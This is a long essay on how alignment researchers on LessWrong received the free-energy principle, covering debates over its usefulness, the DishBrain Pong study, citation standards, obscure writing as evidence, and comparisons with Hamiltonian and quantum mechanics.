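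Since both sides call the free-energy principle a tautology, Byrnes proposed a test for whether a tautology is worth knowing, which is whether it keeps coming up even when people try to avoid it. Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a quantity that never changes, passes. Someone could prove without it that a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum, but Byrnes says this would be no easier than proving the whole theorem first. A piece of mathematical trivia fails because it comes up only when somebody mentions it. Byrnes puts the free-energy principle with the trivia, since he has yet to see "any concrete algorithmic claim about the brain" that wasn't easier to discuss without it.

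Byrnes's challenge is fair, because one good example would answer it. Its weakness is that he means easier "from my perspective", and what people find easy depends on their training. He once designed a control system with several interacting loops, so he would probably find the language of feedback natural whatever the merits of the alternative.

Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* ends with a 21-entry reference list. It offers one example, the DishBrain experiment, in which cultured neurons controlled the paddle in a game of Pong. Leventov also argued that the principle is valuable because it is general. He said that nobody knew whether the first artificial general intelligence would be a reinforcement learner, a swarm or some other design, so alignment researchers needed concepts that would fit any of them. He knew of only two other physics-based frameworks that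 could do this.

That second argument doesn't meet Byrnes's request for a claim about brains, but it gives a reason to question that request, because Leventov wanted a vocabulary for machines that nobody had built. Still, a useful vocabulary should make at least one question about a machine easier to answer, and Leventov mostly promised to show this in an article he was writing.

Byrnes and Leventov made more progress when they discussed a hypothetical lizard. Byrnes had asked readers to suppose that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards it for keeping a comfortable temperature. He thought it simpler to describe this lizard as a reinforcement learner than as an animal "predicting" a constant temperature. Leventov objected that Byrnes was imposing an algorithm on the lizard, when finding out which algorithm best predicts its behaviour is ordinary scientific work. Byrnes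 replied that the algorithm was a premise of the example, and that readers were meant to imagine opening the brain and finding neurons that carried out every step of a textbook method. Leventov admitted that he had skipped that part and agreed that a description of the actual mechanism is more precise. Neither needed a source to settle this. In June 2026 Byrnes revised the post to name the algorithm, which should keep later readers from making the same mistake.

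### Checking the Pong experiment

The reader who took up Leventov's example was apparently the user tailcalled. Byrnes later mentioned this user's complaints about DishBrain. In the comments on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, the reader went through the study's video and figures. The cultured neurons played badly at first and didn't look much better later, when some of their hits seemed lucky. Rallies averaged about one hit, and the paddle seemed to cover almost half the screen, so tailcalled thought neurons that had learned nothing would score about the same.

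The arithmetic supports this. A paddle that covers half the screen hits a randomly arriving ball half the time, so rallies average exactly one hit. But an average near one doesn't rule out learning. If the chance of a hit rose from 50% to 55%, the average would rise only to about 1.2. A chart would then show slightly taller bars for the later minutes of play, which is what tailcalled saw. Kagan and colleagues reported that they didn't observe this learning in control conditions. Telling a small real effect from a statistical accident would require examining those controls closely, which tailcalled didn't do.

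Because Leventov had cited the paper, tailcalled assumed that he had checked it and asked what the misunderstanding was. Leventov answered that he had only skimmed the paper past the abstract and "just deferred to the results". He also linked to a published exchange between the experimenters and other scientists, which he hadn't read either. tailcalled then lost interest in working through the rest of the post until Leventov had removed anything else he hadn't checked.

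Leventov called the matter niche and said he had never offered DishBrain as evidence for active inference, only as a case in which active inference gives the most direct explanation. But elsewhere in the same post he had written that the experiment "looks like evidence" that the step from the principle to active inference holds in neural tissue.

He also conceded that a form of reinforcement learning would be indistinguishable from active inference in such a culture. Even with better data, Byrnes could describe the experiment in his preferred terms, so it isn't the counterexample he had asked for.

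Byrnes later made a similar mistake. When another reader asked him about DishBrain, he linked to a paper he called a more "official-looking" criticism. The reader found that it objected to words like "sentience" but didn't analyze the experiment, and Byrnes agreed. He also said proof that the neurons had learned wouldn't change his mind about the cortex, because loose neurons in a dish lack the wiring that makes a brain work. He compared the method to shaking the parts of a dismantled car in a dumpster to see if the car can drive.

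### Citing sources and arguing on the page

Leventov told tailcalled that he pays attention to philosophical writing on LessWrong if it cites sources and shows some familiarity with analytic philosophy. tailcalled couldn't recall ever paying attention to a philosophical source cited there, and said posts usually present the arguments directly.

Leventov's standard spares readers arguments that others have already had. He pointed out that Ramstead and colleagues had also used Noether's theorem as an example in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, and had said something very close to Byrnes's opening section. They went on to argue that scientists use such a principle to derive theories of particular systems, which experiments can then test. If Byrnes had started from that paper, he could have gone straight to the actual disagreement, which is whether any theory derived this way has been worth the effort.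 Wentworth wasted more effort in the same way when he rediscovered Friston's formula.

The standard tailcalled defended protects readers from relying on a citation's authority alone. A citation shows that somebody published a claim, not that the person citing it has understood or checked it. Leventov argued that simulating every neuron doesn't work even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 of them. He didn't know which paper showed this, but the biologist Michael Levin often mentions it on YouTube. Leventov may well be right, but he didn't give readers a paper to check. When the argument is written out, as with the lizard, a critic can point to the step that fails.

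Leventov and tailcalled both relaxed their standards when it suited them. Leventov sent Byrnes to a literature on mental representation that Leventov himself scarcely understood. When Leventov complained that much of Byrnes's post was opinion without argument, tailcalled said that it didn't need any argument, having run into the same problems while trying to understand the free-energy principle. tailcalled was also "okay with getting a few wrong ideas" about the principle spread, so long as everyone learned that it was bad. That fits poorly with wanting arguments on the page, and it would leave a newcomer unable to tell which of Byrnes's points were sound.

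Byrnes and Leventov came closest to agreeing when Byrnes said he wanted advocates to write sentences like "active inference is illuminating for these brain regions and misleading for those", as people do with other models. Leventov then listed some limits. He thought active inference was a poor model of cognitive dissonance, in which a person's beliefs don't fit together into one consistent probability distribution, and probably not very illuminating about memory. Byrnes replied that this arguably put Leventov outside the group he had been criticizing. So part of their apparent disagreement about the theory was a reaction to how confidently its supporters write.

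### The comparison with Hamiltonian mechanics

One commenter tested Byrnes's reasoning by applying it to a theory that physicists value. Hamiltonian mechanics restates Newton's laws in terms of positions q, momenta p and a single function H, which is usually the total energy:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The commenter wrote that Hamiltonian mechanics is also almost an unfalsifiable tautology. It applies to both atoms and stars, so by Byrnes's reasoning it must be a bad starting point for understanding atoms. A system moving in an abstract space is harder to picture than particles moving in ordinary space, and combining positions with momenta is unnatural. If complaints like these don't discredit Hamiltonian mechanics, it is hard to see why they should discredit the free-energy principle.

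Byrnes answered that Hamiltonian mechanics passes his test. A friend who refused to learn it would still come across nearly all of it when doing quantum mechanics or working out which quantities a system conserves. The second equation shows how it helps find conserved quantities. If H doesn't depend on some position q, then dp/dt is zero and the matching momentum never changes. Byrnes thinks Hamiltonian mechanics makes some things more confusing and others much easier, but his experience of the free-energy principle is "100% the former and 0% the latter".

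The comparison weakened Byrnes's post by showing that most of the complaints on his list are weak on their own, because a very general and unintuitive theory can still be useful. Byrnes more or less accepted this when he called his request for an example the "real crux". When another reader pointed out that the laws of physics apply to everything too, Byrnes admitted that his line about bacteria and brains had been a bit unfair. But he argued that the laws of physics determine what happens next from a given starting state, whereas knowing that something maintains its bodily integrity leaves almost every question about its brain open.

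By tailcalled's standard this exchange went well, since two short comments without citations were enough to identify the point that mattered. But neither addressed whether the free-energy principle resembles Hamiltonian mechanics. Another commenter on the post came closer to that question, having spent a lot of time searching the primary sources for a statement and proof like those textbooks give for Noether's theorem, and having found only verbal formulations or mathematics that didn't amount to one.

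In *Forced Friends*, Radomski and Dołęga (2024) surveyed the literature on a closely related comparison, between the free-energy principle and Hamilton's principle of stationary action. They found that writers make the comparison loosely, calling the free-energy principle similar to Hamilton's, analogous to it, equivalent to it or even a version of it. On the strong reading, the two principles are equivalent and apply to the same physical phenomena, while on the weak reading they are only analogous. Radomski and Dołęga reject the idea that the free-energy principle is the new Hamilton's principle. If the two are only analogous, the success of the older one is no evidence that the newer one will be useful. This doesn't undermine the commenter's argument, which needed only one example of a useful tautology, but a supporter who wants to borrow the prestige of physics needs more than an analogy.

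Jeff Beck, who defended the principle in the same comments, said its purpose is to produce good definitions. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that any property defines a set. Russell's paradox refuted this with the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it didn't. Beck thinks ordinary talk about beliefs and agents could hide a similar contradiction, and that nobody will know until someone defines the terms mathematically. Byrnes replied that if he understood a robot's algorithm well enough to answer any question about what it would do, he wouldn't miss a definition of what it believes.

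Beck would therefore count a good definition as a result, while Byrnes would hardly count it at all. This disagreement also exists within alignment research. Agent foundations looks for definitions of the same kind, and Byrnes says he finds such work only sometimes helpful, and then only slightly. An agent foundations researcher could reject Byrnes's demand for an algorithm and still ask Beck to state the definition and show that it gives sensible answers.

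### An outside reader of both literatures

Schwarz, who works on decision theory and belongs to neither group, has assessed a theory from each side. In *The lure of free energy* (2013), he complained that Friston "isn't very good at explaining what exactly the theory says", and then tried to work it out for himself.

He found that "perception minimizes free energy" could mean either that the brain runs one particular algorithm for approximating Bayes' theorem or that it gets close to the right answer by some method. If the brain turned out to use random sampling instead, only the second claim would still be true. To connect perception and action with staying alive, he had to guess that the target probabilities are the frequencies with which organisms of a given type are in each state. He called the result the unified theory "as far as I can tell" and rejected it, citing counterexamples such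 as mating, which is extremely rare in many species even though individuals actively seek it.

*On Functional Decision Theory* publishes the objections Schwarz made in 2018 when he refereed a manuscript by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI for a journal. The manuscript's theory, functional decision theory (FDT), is one of the best-known products of agent foundations. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if FDT recommended a certain action, rather than what would happen if the agent took it. Suppose that paying a blackmailer one dollar would save someone from ruin. FDT recommends refusing, even to someone who is already being blackmailed, because if it recommended paying, blackmailers who are good at predicting people would target its followers.

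Schwarz thinks this advice is "insane", but he didn't count that against publication, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads. He thinks a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. In his view, the manuscript met only the first of these criteria.

Some of his complaints were about clarity. In parts of the manuscript the agent supposes that it performs an action, and in others that FDT recommends it, which isn't always the same thing. What FDT recommends is also a mathematical fact, so supposing that it recommends something else means supposing a falsehood. In ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, including contradictory outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares flagged this as an open question but didn't explain how to avoid it. He also noted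 that they didn't mention two similar earlier proposals, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

| | Free-energy principle | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| What Schwarz assessed | Several published papers | One manuscript under review |
| What he found unclear | Which probabilities free energy refers to | What the agent is to suppose, and how |
| Missing predecessors | Not among his complaints | Fisher and Gauthier |
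| His view of the theory | Too unspecific and implausible | Unpersuasive, with some "insane" advice |

Schwarz could reconstruct the central idea in both Friston's papers and the FDT manuscript, and then disagreed with it. Friston's papers had been through peer review and still left him guessing, so journal publication doesn't guarantee the clarity he asks for. The manuscript showed the ignorance of prior work that Leventov worries about, and it left gaps in an argument that was supposed to be explicit. However, Schwarz judged the papers and the manuscript under different conditions, and as a decision theorist he had his own position to defend against FDT.

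Schwarz was also unusual in explaining himself publicly. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people around LessWrong take the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists don't and had discussed it little in public. Schwarz wrote that the editors rejected the paper mainly because it wasn't nearly as clear and accurate as it could have been, not because its authors were outsiders or had broken some obscure academic rule.

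LessWrong readers can also expect a critic to know their literature, much as Leventov did with Byrnes. In a discussion of Wolfgang Schwarz's report, on the page *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one reader protested that articles on Arbital, an explanatory website, had already dealt with all of this. A later post, *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, calls several of his criticisms unfair or wrong and warns that the post won't make much sense to people who don't know the theory.

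The commenter dxu argued that Schwarz had assumed, without noticing, that how you got into a situation is irrelevant to what you should do now. In dxu's view, a person facing blackmail can't be sure they are real, because they might be the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz replied in 2020 that he does hold the assumption, finds it plausible, and had found no convincing argument against it in the paper or the comment.

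Another LessWrong reader partly agreed with him, pointing out that the paper doesn't state or defend the philosophical positions dxu's explanation needs. This reader thought it premature to blame the paper's failure on philosophers' inability to question their assumptions.

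## Whether obscure writing is evidence against a theory

While arguing with Leventov about the neurons that played Pong, tailcalled admitted to not knowing enough neuroscience to choose between active inference and reinforcement learning as explanations, and judged by the writing instead. Tailcalled said that people who work on active inference "write a lot of incomprehensible stuff", whereas Byrnes is easy to follow. Byrnes therefore seemed more reliable to tailcalled, who thought that explaining something simply is usually "a good proxy for understanding the phenomenon well".

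Five years earlier, in the thread under *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, jamii was "leaning towards 'the emperor has no clothes'". Neither of them wrote out a full argument, but the reasoning seems to go like this:

1. People who understand something can usually explain it clearly.
2. Few people have explained the free-energy principle clearly.
3. So its proponents probably understand less than they claim.
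4. So a busy reader may skip it.

jamii's suspicion rested on more than Friston's prose. Nobody else seemed to have produced an accessible worked example either, although many people said they understood the theory and thought it important. jamii also believed that nobody had used it to solve a problem, even a trivial one, and couldn't find a good comparison with existing models. These last two complaints would count against a beautifully written theory as well.

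The conclusion about reading time can hold even if the conclusion about understanding is wrong. Suppose a sound theory would save an alignment researcher 100 hours of later work. If learning it from the original papers takes 500 hours (Sennesh spent two years on them), the researcher should skip it even if it is certainly sound. If a good tutorial cuts the time to 20 hours, the theory is worth learning if it has more than a one in five chance of being sound. jamii's decision was about reading time, since it came with an offer to return if somebody wrote a working example.

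But skipping a theory for lack of time gives a reader no grounds for telling others it is wrong. And if everyone skips it, nobody will learn it well enough to write a tutorial.

### How much bad writing should count

Unclear writing is weaker evidence that a theory's proponents don't understand it if people who do understand their subject often explain it badly too. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the proponents understand their theory, and 90% of groups that don't understand their own theory fail to explain it clearly. If 30% of groups that do understand theirs also fail, unclear writing lowers that chance to 25%. If 60% of the groups that understand theirs fail, the chance falls only to 40%.

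There are reasons to think the second figure is nearer the truth for this theory. Friston invented statistical methods that brain-imaging laboratories use every day, so he can be hard to read without being technically incompetent, though this doesn't show that he is right about agency. Sennesh complained that Friston treats models with very different empirical content as if they were the same, but added that most people in neuroscience and cognitive science do something similar to make a model fit one experiment. A whole field can have this bad habit without being confused about its subject.

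It is also hard to tell an unclear explanation from a clear one that readers misunderstand. Andrew Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, cites Ronald Fisher's work on P values as a model of clear writing with few equations. Researchers still routinely mistake P values for false-positive rates. Fernandes blames the readers and thinks biologists urgently need to learn more mathematics.

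jamii's claim that nobody had produced an accessible worked example was too broad even in 2018. Bogacz's tutorial had come out the year before, and it works through an animal estimating the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. But the tutorial is about perception and learning, and jamii wanted to see an agent choose between slot machines. For action the complaint was fair at the time, and it has since lost much of its force. Kulveit told Filan that the 2022 textbook is "at least decent" and that some of its chapters are relatively easy to read.

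Readers can also call a passage obscure when something else bothers them. Leventov summarized his argument about utility functions and observations in a few sentences, which tailcalled called "obscurantism", especially from someone who hadn't read the paper he was citing. When Leventov asked which part was obscure, tailcalled returned to the Pong study. The passage is open to dispute, but it isn't hard to follow. By then tailcalled seems to have stopped trusting Leventov, which is a reasonable response to an unchecked citation but a different complaint from obscurity.

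### The comparison with quantum mechanics

Kulveit's answer to the argument from obscurity is that unfinished theories are messy. He told Filan that people are used to theories that others have had a hundred years to tidy up, whereas active inference reminds him of quantum mechanics in the 1920s. He doesn't think the theory's lack of a "nice clean shape" is very strong evidence that it is all wrong. He also said he wasn't sure whether the ambition to explain everything with the free-energy principle was too bold.

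It also answers a question from the 2018 thread. A reader had asked whether anyone knew of a historical case in which someone had a key insight but still met jamii's criteria for an emperor without clothes. Quantum mechanics is only half an example, because it was confusing but solved problems almost at once. Werner Heisenberg's version used matrices and Erwin Schrödinger's used waves, and they looked nothing alike. By early 1926, physicists had derived the same energy levels for hydrogen from both:

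Eₙ = −13.6 eV / n²

An electron in a hydrogen atom that drops from level 3 to level 2 gives off 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. Anyone with a spectroscope could check this without understanding either version of quantum mechanics. Niels Bohr's older model had already given the same levels, but it failed for helium, and by the end of the decade the new theory gave a good value for helium too. Schrödinger had also argued in 1926 that the two versions were equivalent, so physicists soon had reason to think they were discussing the same theory.

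People remember quantum mechanics because it succeeded. In 1924, Bohr and two colleagues proposed another unfinished theory, in which atoms conserve energy only on average. Experiments refuted it within about a year. That theory was wrong but not empty, since experimenters could test its predictions. An empty theory could stay messy for decades, because no result would force its supporters to choose between versions.

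By these standards the free-energy principle is a mixed case. Researchers have worked out how several formulas for expected free energy are related, and programmers can run an active inference agent without settling what the principle means. The tidying has been slow, though. Paul Dirac published a textbook on quantum mechanics in 1930, five years after Heisenberg's first paper, while the textbook on active inference came sixteen years after Friston extended his theory to action. (Far more people were working on quantum mechanics.)

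The theory most needs a precise prediction that experiments can check, like the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Sennesh suggested a candidate in 2018. Free energy measures the pursuit of goals and the exploration of alternatives in the same units, so once someone specifies how sharp an agent's goals are, the theory determines how much the agent should explore. He thought this ought to make the principle testable. For a meaningful test, an experimenter would have to estimate a person's sharpness from one task and use it to predict how much the same person explores in another, because otherwise almost any amount of exploration would fit some value of sharpness.

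### Respect for what readers can't follow

Obscurity can also make people think too well of a theory. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that readers often think a text they don't understand is profound if its author is already an intellectual authority. They trust that the text makes sense, so they take their own difficulty as a sign of its depth. Sperber thinks this effect can escalate in a group. If ten people can't follow a paper and each assumes that the other nine can, all ten may recommend it.

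Friston's case fits in some ways. The WIRED profile that described whole rooms of baffled experts also called him a genius in its title. jamii noticed that many people claimed to understand the theory but could not show anyone else how it worked. But the difficulty irritated the Columbia journal club and the commenters on Alexander's post, and Friston had earned his reputation in brain imaging.

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports, and paid them 50 cents each. They read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among the Meriam of the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects finding work, and rated the quality of each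 study from 0 to 100.

Half of the participants saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or defined any of the symbols. Eriksson then subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the altered one.

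| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the altered abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The results for the first two groups are compatible with no effect. Having read a lot of research didn't protect people, since participants who had read over 100 reports favoured the altered abstract at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson points out that he didn't test why the groups differed, and that something other than mathematical training could be responsible.

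Most alignment theorists have a background in mathematics or computing, so they resemble the group that wasn't impressed by the equation. They may be more easily swayed by neuroscience. Eriksson cites an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience added, but neuroscientists didn't. A paper that combines stochastic calculus with neuroanatomy contains something that nearly every reader has to take on trust.

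The two experiments weaken one argument for the theory, which is that many intelligent people admire it. This leaves the theory with less support, but it isn't a reason to think the theory false. The experiments also can't show that respect for Friston is undeserved, because his equations do mean something.

### Equations, jargon and citations

Several researchers have used citation counts to measure whether difficult writing reduces a paper's readership. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, studied all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. They counted the equations printed on their own lines in each paper and the citations it had received by May 2011, excluding self-citations.

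Each extra equation per page of main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from non-theoretical papers. Equations in an appendix showed no such association. Fawcett and Higginson identified theoretical citing papers by searching titles and abstracts for "model" and related words, a method that correctly classified about 85% of a sample they checked by hand.

The percentages probably exaggerate the effect on a typical paper. The statistical model lets the effect vary with a paper's length, and the 28% seems to apply to a paper of zero pages, since the model's baseline is about 29 citations while the papers averaged 45. For a ten-page paper, the same coefficients imply a drop of roughly 12%, although rounding makes this figure imprecise.

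Four critical letters followed. James Gibbons (2012) reanalysed the data in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, letting the effect differ between journals. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, citations rose with the density of equations. Gibbons also pointed out that biologists may be less interested in theory, perhaps sensibly, since most proposed theories are likely to be wrong. Citation counts can't show whether readers dislike equations or lack interest in what the equations are about.

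Fernandes objected that a correlation doesn't show that equations cause the lower citation rates, and that being cited is different from being understood. Chitnis and Smith (2012) wanted readers to work as hard to understand theory as authors do to explain it. Fawcett and Higginson called for "more explanation, not fewer equations" in the subtitle of their *Reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes, Gibbons, and Kane* (2012).

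In physics, where nearly everyone reads equations, the pattern is weaker. In *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, Higginson and Fawcett (2016) analysed papers from *Physical Review Letters* and found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page, though they acknowledge that equation density explains only a small part of the variation in citations. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, the physicists who had collected the data, disputed even the 6%. In their *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (2016), they say that citation data are too noisy to attribute lower citation counts to mathematics.

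Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 articles on cave research and found that papers with a larger share of jargon in their titles and abstracts tended to receive fewer citations. According to *Jargon in Science*, a press report on the study, Martínez thinks the field is especially full of jargon because caves attract anthropologists, geologists, zoologists and ecologists, and each group brings its own terms. The free-energy principle has similarly borrowed terms from physics, statistics and neuroscience.

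However, papers with more jargon aren't always cited less. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (2015) tested common writing advice on over a million abstracts. Following half of the recommendations, including those to be brief and clear, was associated with fewer citations.

*Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 12 million abstracts, helps to explain the conflict. It counts as jargon both words typical of one subfield and ordinary words that a subfield uses in its own sense, as active inference does with "surprise". In psychology and mathematics, abstracts with more jargon got more citations within five years, but from a narrower range of subfields. Specialized words were associated with narrower reach in all 19 fields. Lucy and colleagues warn that these associations don't establish causes.

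If the pattern does reflect what readers do, a researcher who writes mainly for colleagues gains little by avoiding jargon. They also mention that specialized vocabulary can signal expertise to other insiders. Either reason could lead someone who understands the subject to write obscurely.

These studies can't show why alignment theorists didn't read Friston. They compare papers by how often other academic papers cite them, so they don't count a reader like jamii, who reported giving up in a forum comment. They also don't measure whether a paper is correct. Friston is among the most cited neuroscientists alive, partly for his imaging methods, so his equations have done little to stop academics from citing him. It would be more informative to give some alignment researchers an original passage and others a rewritten version that Friston accepts, then ask both groups what the passage claims.

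### When clear prose is cheap

tailcalled's rule of thumb assumes that it is hard to write clearly about something you don't understand. AI has made this much easier. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, and so may reviewers, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

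AI writing help can make a clear account of a theory weaker evidence that its author understands it, and an unclear account stronger evidence that the author doesn't. Suppose that without AI, 60% of people who understand a theory and 10% of those who don't can write a clear account of it. A clear account then favours understanding by six to one. If AI raises the figures to 90% and 60%, that ratio falls to 1.5 to one. The ratio for an unclear account, which favours a lack of understanding, rises from 2.25 to one to four to one. This assumes that authors use the help available. Friston's best-known papers are older than these tools, so the change doesn't make their obscurity stronger evidence against understanding, but a clear new introduction to the free-energy principle is now weaker evidence that its author understands it.

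AI can also reduce reading time, because a reader can ask a model to explain a difficult paper. If this cuts the time from 500 hours to 20, bad writing is no longer much of an excuse for skipping the paper. But a fluent explanation may hide the fact that the original leaves out a step, such as the one from beliefs about the present to plans for the future. Readers can partly guard against this by asking for a small numerical example and checking the arithmetic.

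A video is harder to fake than a paper, but an author can still read out a script that AI wrote. Unexpected questions are a better test, and forum comments have long provided them. In the 2018 thread, Sennesh cited the complete class theorem from decision theory to assure jamii that any utility function could be turned into a prior, as long as it didn't grow too fast. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how this fitted with the St. Petersburg game, in which the expected winnings are infinite because the prizes double as fast as their probabilities halve. Sennesh then gave an equally readable answer that stated the theorem for *bounded* utility functions, a stricter condition.

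## What readers concluded once they understood

If obscure writing were the only thing keeping alignment theorists away from the free-energy principle, most of those who came to understand it should have agreed with it or found a use for it. If they still objected, the theory itself must be part of what separates the two groups.

Readers' remaining objections can concern legibility, relevance or truth. A clearer text would remove objections about legibility. Readers who object on relevance grant that the theory may be right but see no use for it, while those who object on truth think a claim is false or unsupported.

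### Books and tutorials

The fullest introduction is the textbook *Active Inference* by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2022), which is free to download. They concede that the relations between surprise, entropy, uncertainty, prediction error and free energy are sometimes unclear and have caused confusion. They distinguish variational free energy, which concerns present and past observations, from expected free energy, which concerns future ones. They also say explicitly that an agent's model can't just copy the world, because the model has to include the conditions the agent needs to stay alive. Readers in the 2018 thread had been piecing this together from scattered papers.

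Lundh, a psychologist, came across the principle while reading about the origins of consciousness. The book and two shorter pieces by Friston helped him understand it well enough to distinguish surprisal from ordinary surprise and answer the dark-room objection himself.

Friston and colleagues were less successful with *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. They promise a conversational style, build each section around an equation or two, and answer common questions in footnotes. But the first of these questions is why the flow in the Langevin equation doesn't depend on time, and the next is where a divergence term comes from (the answer involves Stratonovich path integrals). These are questions from people who already do statistical physics, and the paper probably is simpler for them.

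*Explaining the Free Energy Principle to my past self* goes through much the same derivation for readers who know single-variable calculus and a little probability. It has a good example of why a Markov blanket isn't enough to define a thing. Someone who joins a cult and never recovers from the trauma still has a blanket, but arguably isn't the same "thing" as before, so the derivation also needs a steady state. Another example illustrates the pull back towards normal conditions by comparing a person moved from Massachusetts to Egypt, who feels hot but survives, with one moved to the sun, who dies.

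The explainer, whose author thanks Kulveit for clearing up some early confusions, concludes that the principle is a very precise tautology: things that exist over time will go on existing over time. Byrnes also calls it a tautology, but the explainer still finds it useful as a modelling recipe. You choose which states are inside, outside and on the boundary, then choose a probability distribution over them, and the result is a model that can turn out to be wrong.

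Shorter introductions appeared on the forums, but few people seem to have noticed them. The figures below come from the list of posts under the wiki entry by Leventov and plex.

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the Free-Energy Theory of Mind | December 2016 | 0 | 0 |
| Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle | March 2023 | 155 | 55 |
| Clarifying the free energy principle (with quotes) | October 2023 | 8 | 0 |
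| The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get | April 2025 | 10 | 5 |

The 2016 post only links to an essay on Medium. The account name contains the initials of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, the Alignment Forum's predecessor, so the link was probably posted where alignment researchers would see it. Two days later the same account linked to a second essay, on free energy, reinforcement and utility. Neither post has any points or comments, though some of the old forum's votes may have been lost in the move. Byrnes already had a large readership, so the gap in scores doesn't show that people preferred criticism to explanation. But a LessWrong reader in 2023 was much more likely to come across an argument against the principle than an introduction to it.

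Christopher King wrote the 2025 post because earlier explanations had confused him. The rest of its title summarizes the idea that the agent minimizes surprise about its *actions* and treats its preferences about the future as evidence. Suppose an animal is equally likely, before any planning, to stay in a dark room or go out. It will be fed tomorrow with probability 0.05 if it stays and 0.8 if it goes. If the animal treats "I am fed tomorrow" as already observed, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.8/0.85, or 94%, that it went out. Staying then has a surprise of 2.83, compared with 0.06 for going out, so staying is the more surprising action even though the dark room is still quiet. This takes one application of Bayes' theorem and no physics. It doesn't explain why the animal treats food as settled, and several other readers got stuck on that.

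### What they still objected to

The table lists readers who left a verdict and some record of how they had reached it.

| Reader | Preparation | What remained | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sennesh | Two years with the papers | It says little about any particular mind, and the papers are badly written | Relevance, legibility |
| Millidge | A doctorate in the field | No practical gain over reinforcement learning, faulty derivations, weak evidence from brains | Relevance, truth |
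| Byrnes | Mainly five books, plus papers and help from Sennesh and Millidge | It makes nothing easier to discuss, and wanting isn't expecting | Relevance, truth |
| Beck | Not stated, but at home in the mathematics | Proponents present it badly | Legibility |
| Lundh | The textbook and shorter pieces | Bacteria don't seem capable of beliefs | Legibility, perhaps truth |
| Janus | Learned the theory after writing "Simulators" | It's unclear where an agent's optimism comes from | Truth (an open question) |

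Sennesh was disappointed with people who called the theory "bullshit", but he also called it a "hot mess" as an account of computation and psychology. He compared it to explaining a desktop computer by saying that it keeps trying to satisfy the logic of its circuits, which is true of every program it could run. Learning the grammar of C, he wrote, doesn't teach you the architecture of the video game Half-Life 2, though it would be a big advance for someone who had never heard of programming languages and was wondering how the monsters got into the shiny box.

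Sennesh also gave an example of how little the principle determines. He proposed that the brain models the lasting causes behind its sensations and always leaves room for causes it hasn't met yet. A dark room cuts it off from those causes, so minimizing surprise would require an agent to explore and control as much of the world as possible. Another commenter objected that people are sometimes happy to fool their senses, as with diet soda. Sennesh answered that he had mainly wanted to show how radically the result changes with the modelling assumptions. That's a serious limitation for alignment theorists, who want to know whether an agent will stay put or try to control everything.

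Beren Millidge started his doctorate excited about active inference and reached what he considers the frontier of the field as it stood in 2020–2021. He first scaled it up with neural networks, which worked about as well as ordinary deep reinforcement learning. So he asked how the two differed, and found that they hardly did. Reinforcement learning has a probabilistic version called control as inference. It adds an imaginary observation, "this step was optimal", to the agent's model, with a probability that rises with the reward r for taking action a in state s:

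p(optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Rewards are zero or negative here, so a reward of 0 gives a probability of 1 and a reward of −2 gives about 0.14. The agent then infers which actions it would take if every step were optimal. Active inference puts the reward into the distribution over observations instead. The two objectives differ slightly, but researchers can adapt methods from one to the other.

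A fuller version of the wiki entry by Leventov and plex describes active inference as "formally equivalent" to control as inference. This is a slightly stronger claim than Millidge's, since he still found a difference in the objectives, but it presents one of his main conclusions to anyone who looks up the subject on LessWrong.

Millidge couldn't derive expected free energy from a standard Bayesian treatment, and he judged that existing derivations were either wrong or largely assumed their conclusion. He did find a difference in exploration. An agent seeks information if it minimizes the divergence between the outcomes it gets and those it prefers, whereas other objectives amount to ordinary utility maximization. He thought this distinction might matter for alignment, but for building agents he saw no particular advantage over adding an exploration bonus to reinforcement learning. In his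 2024 retrospective, he also called the evidence from neuroscience quite weak.

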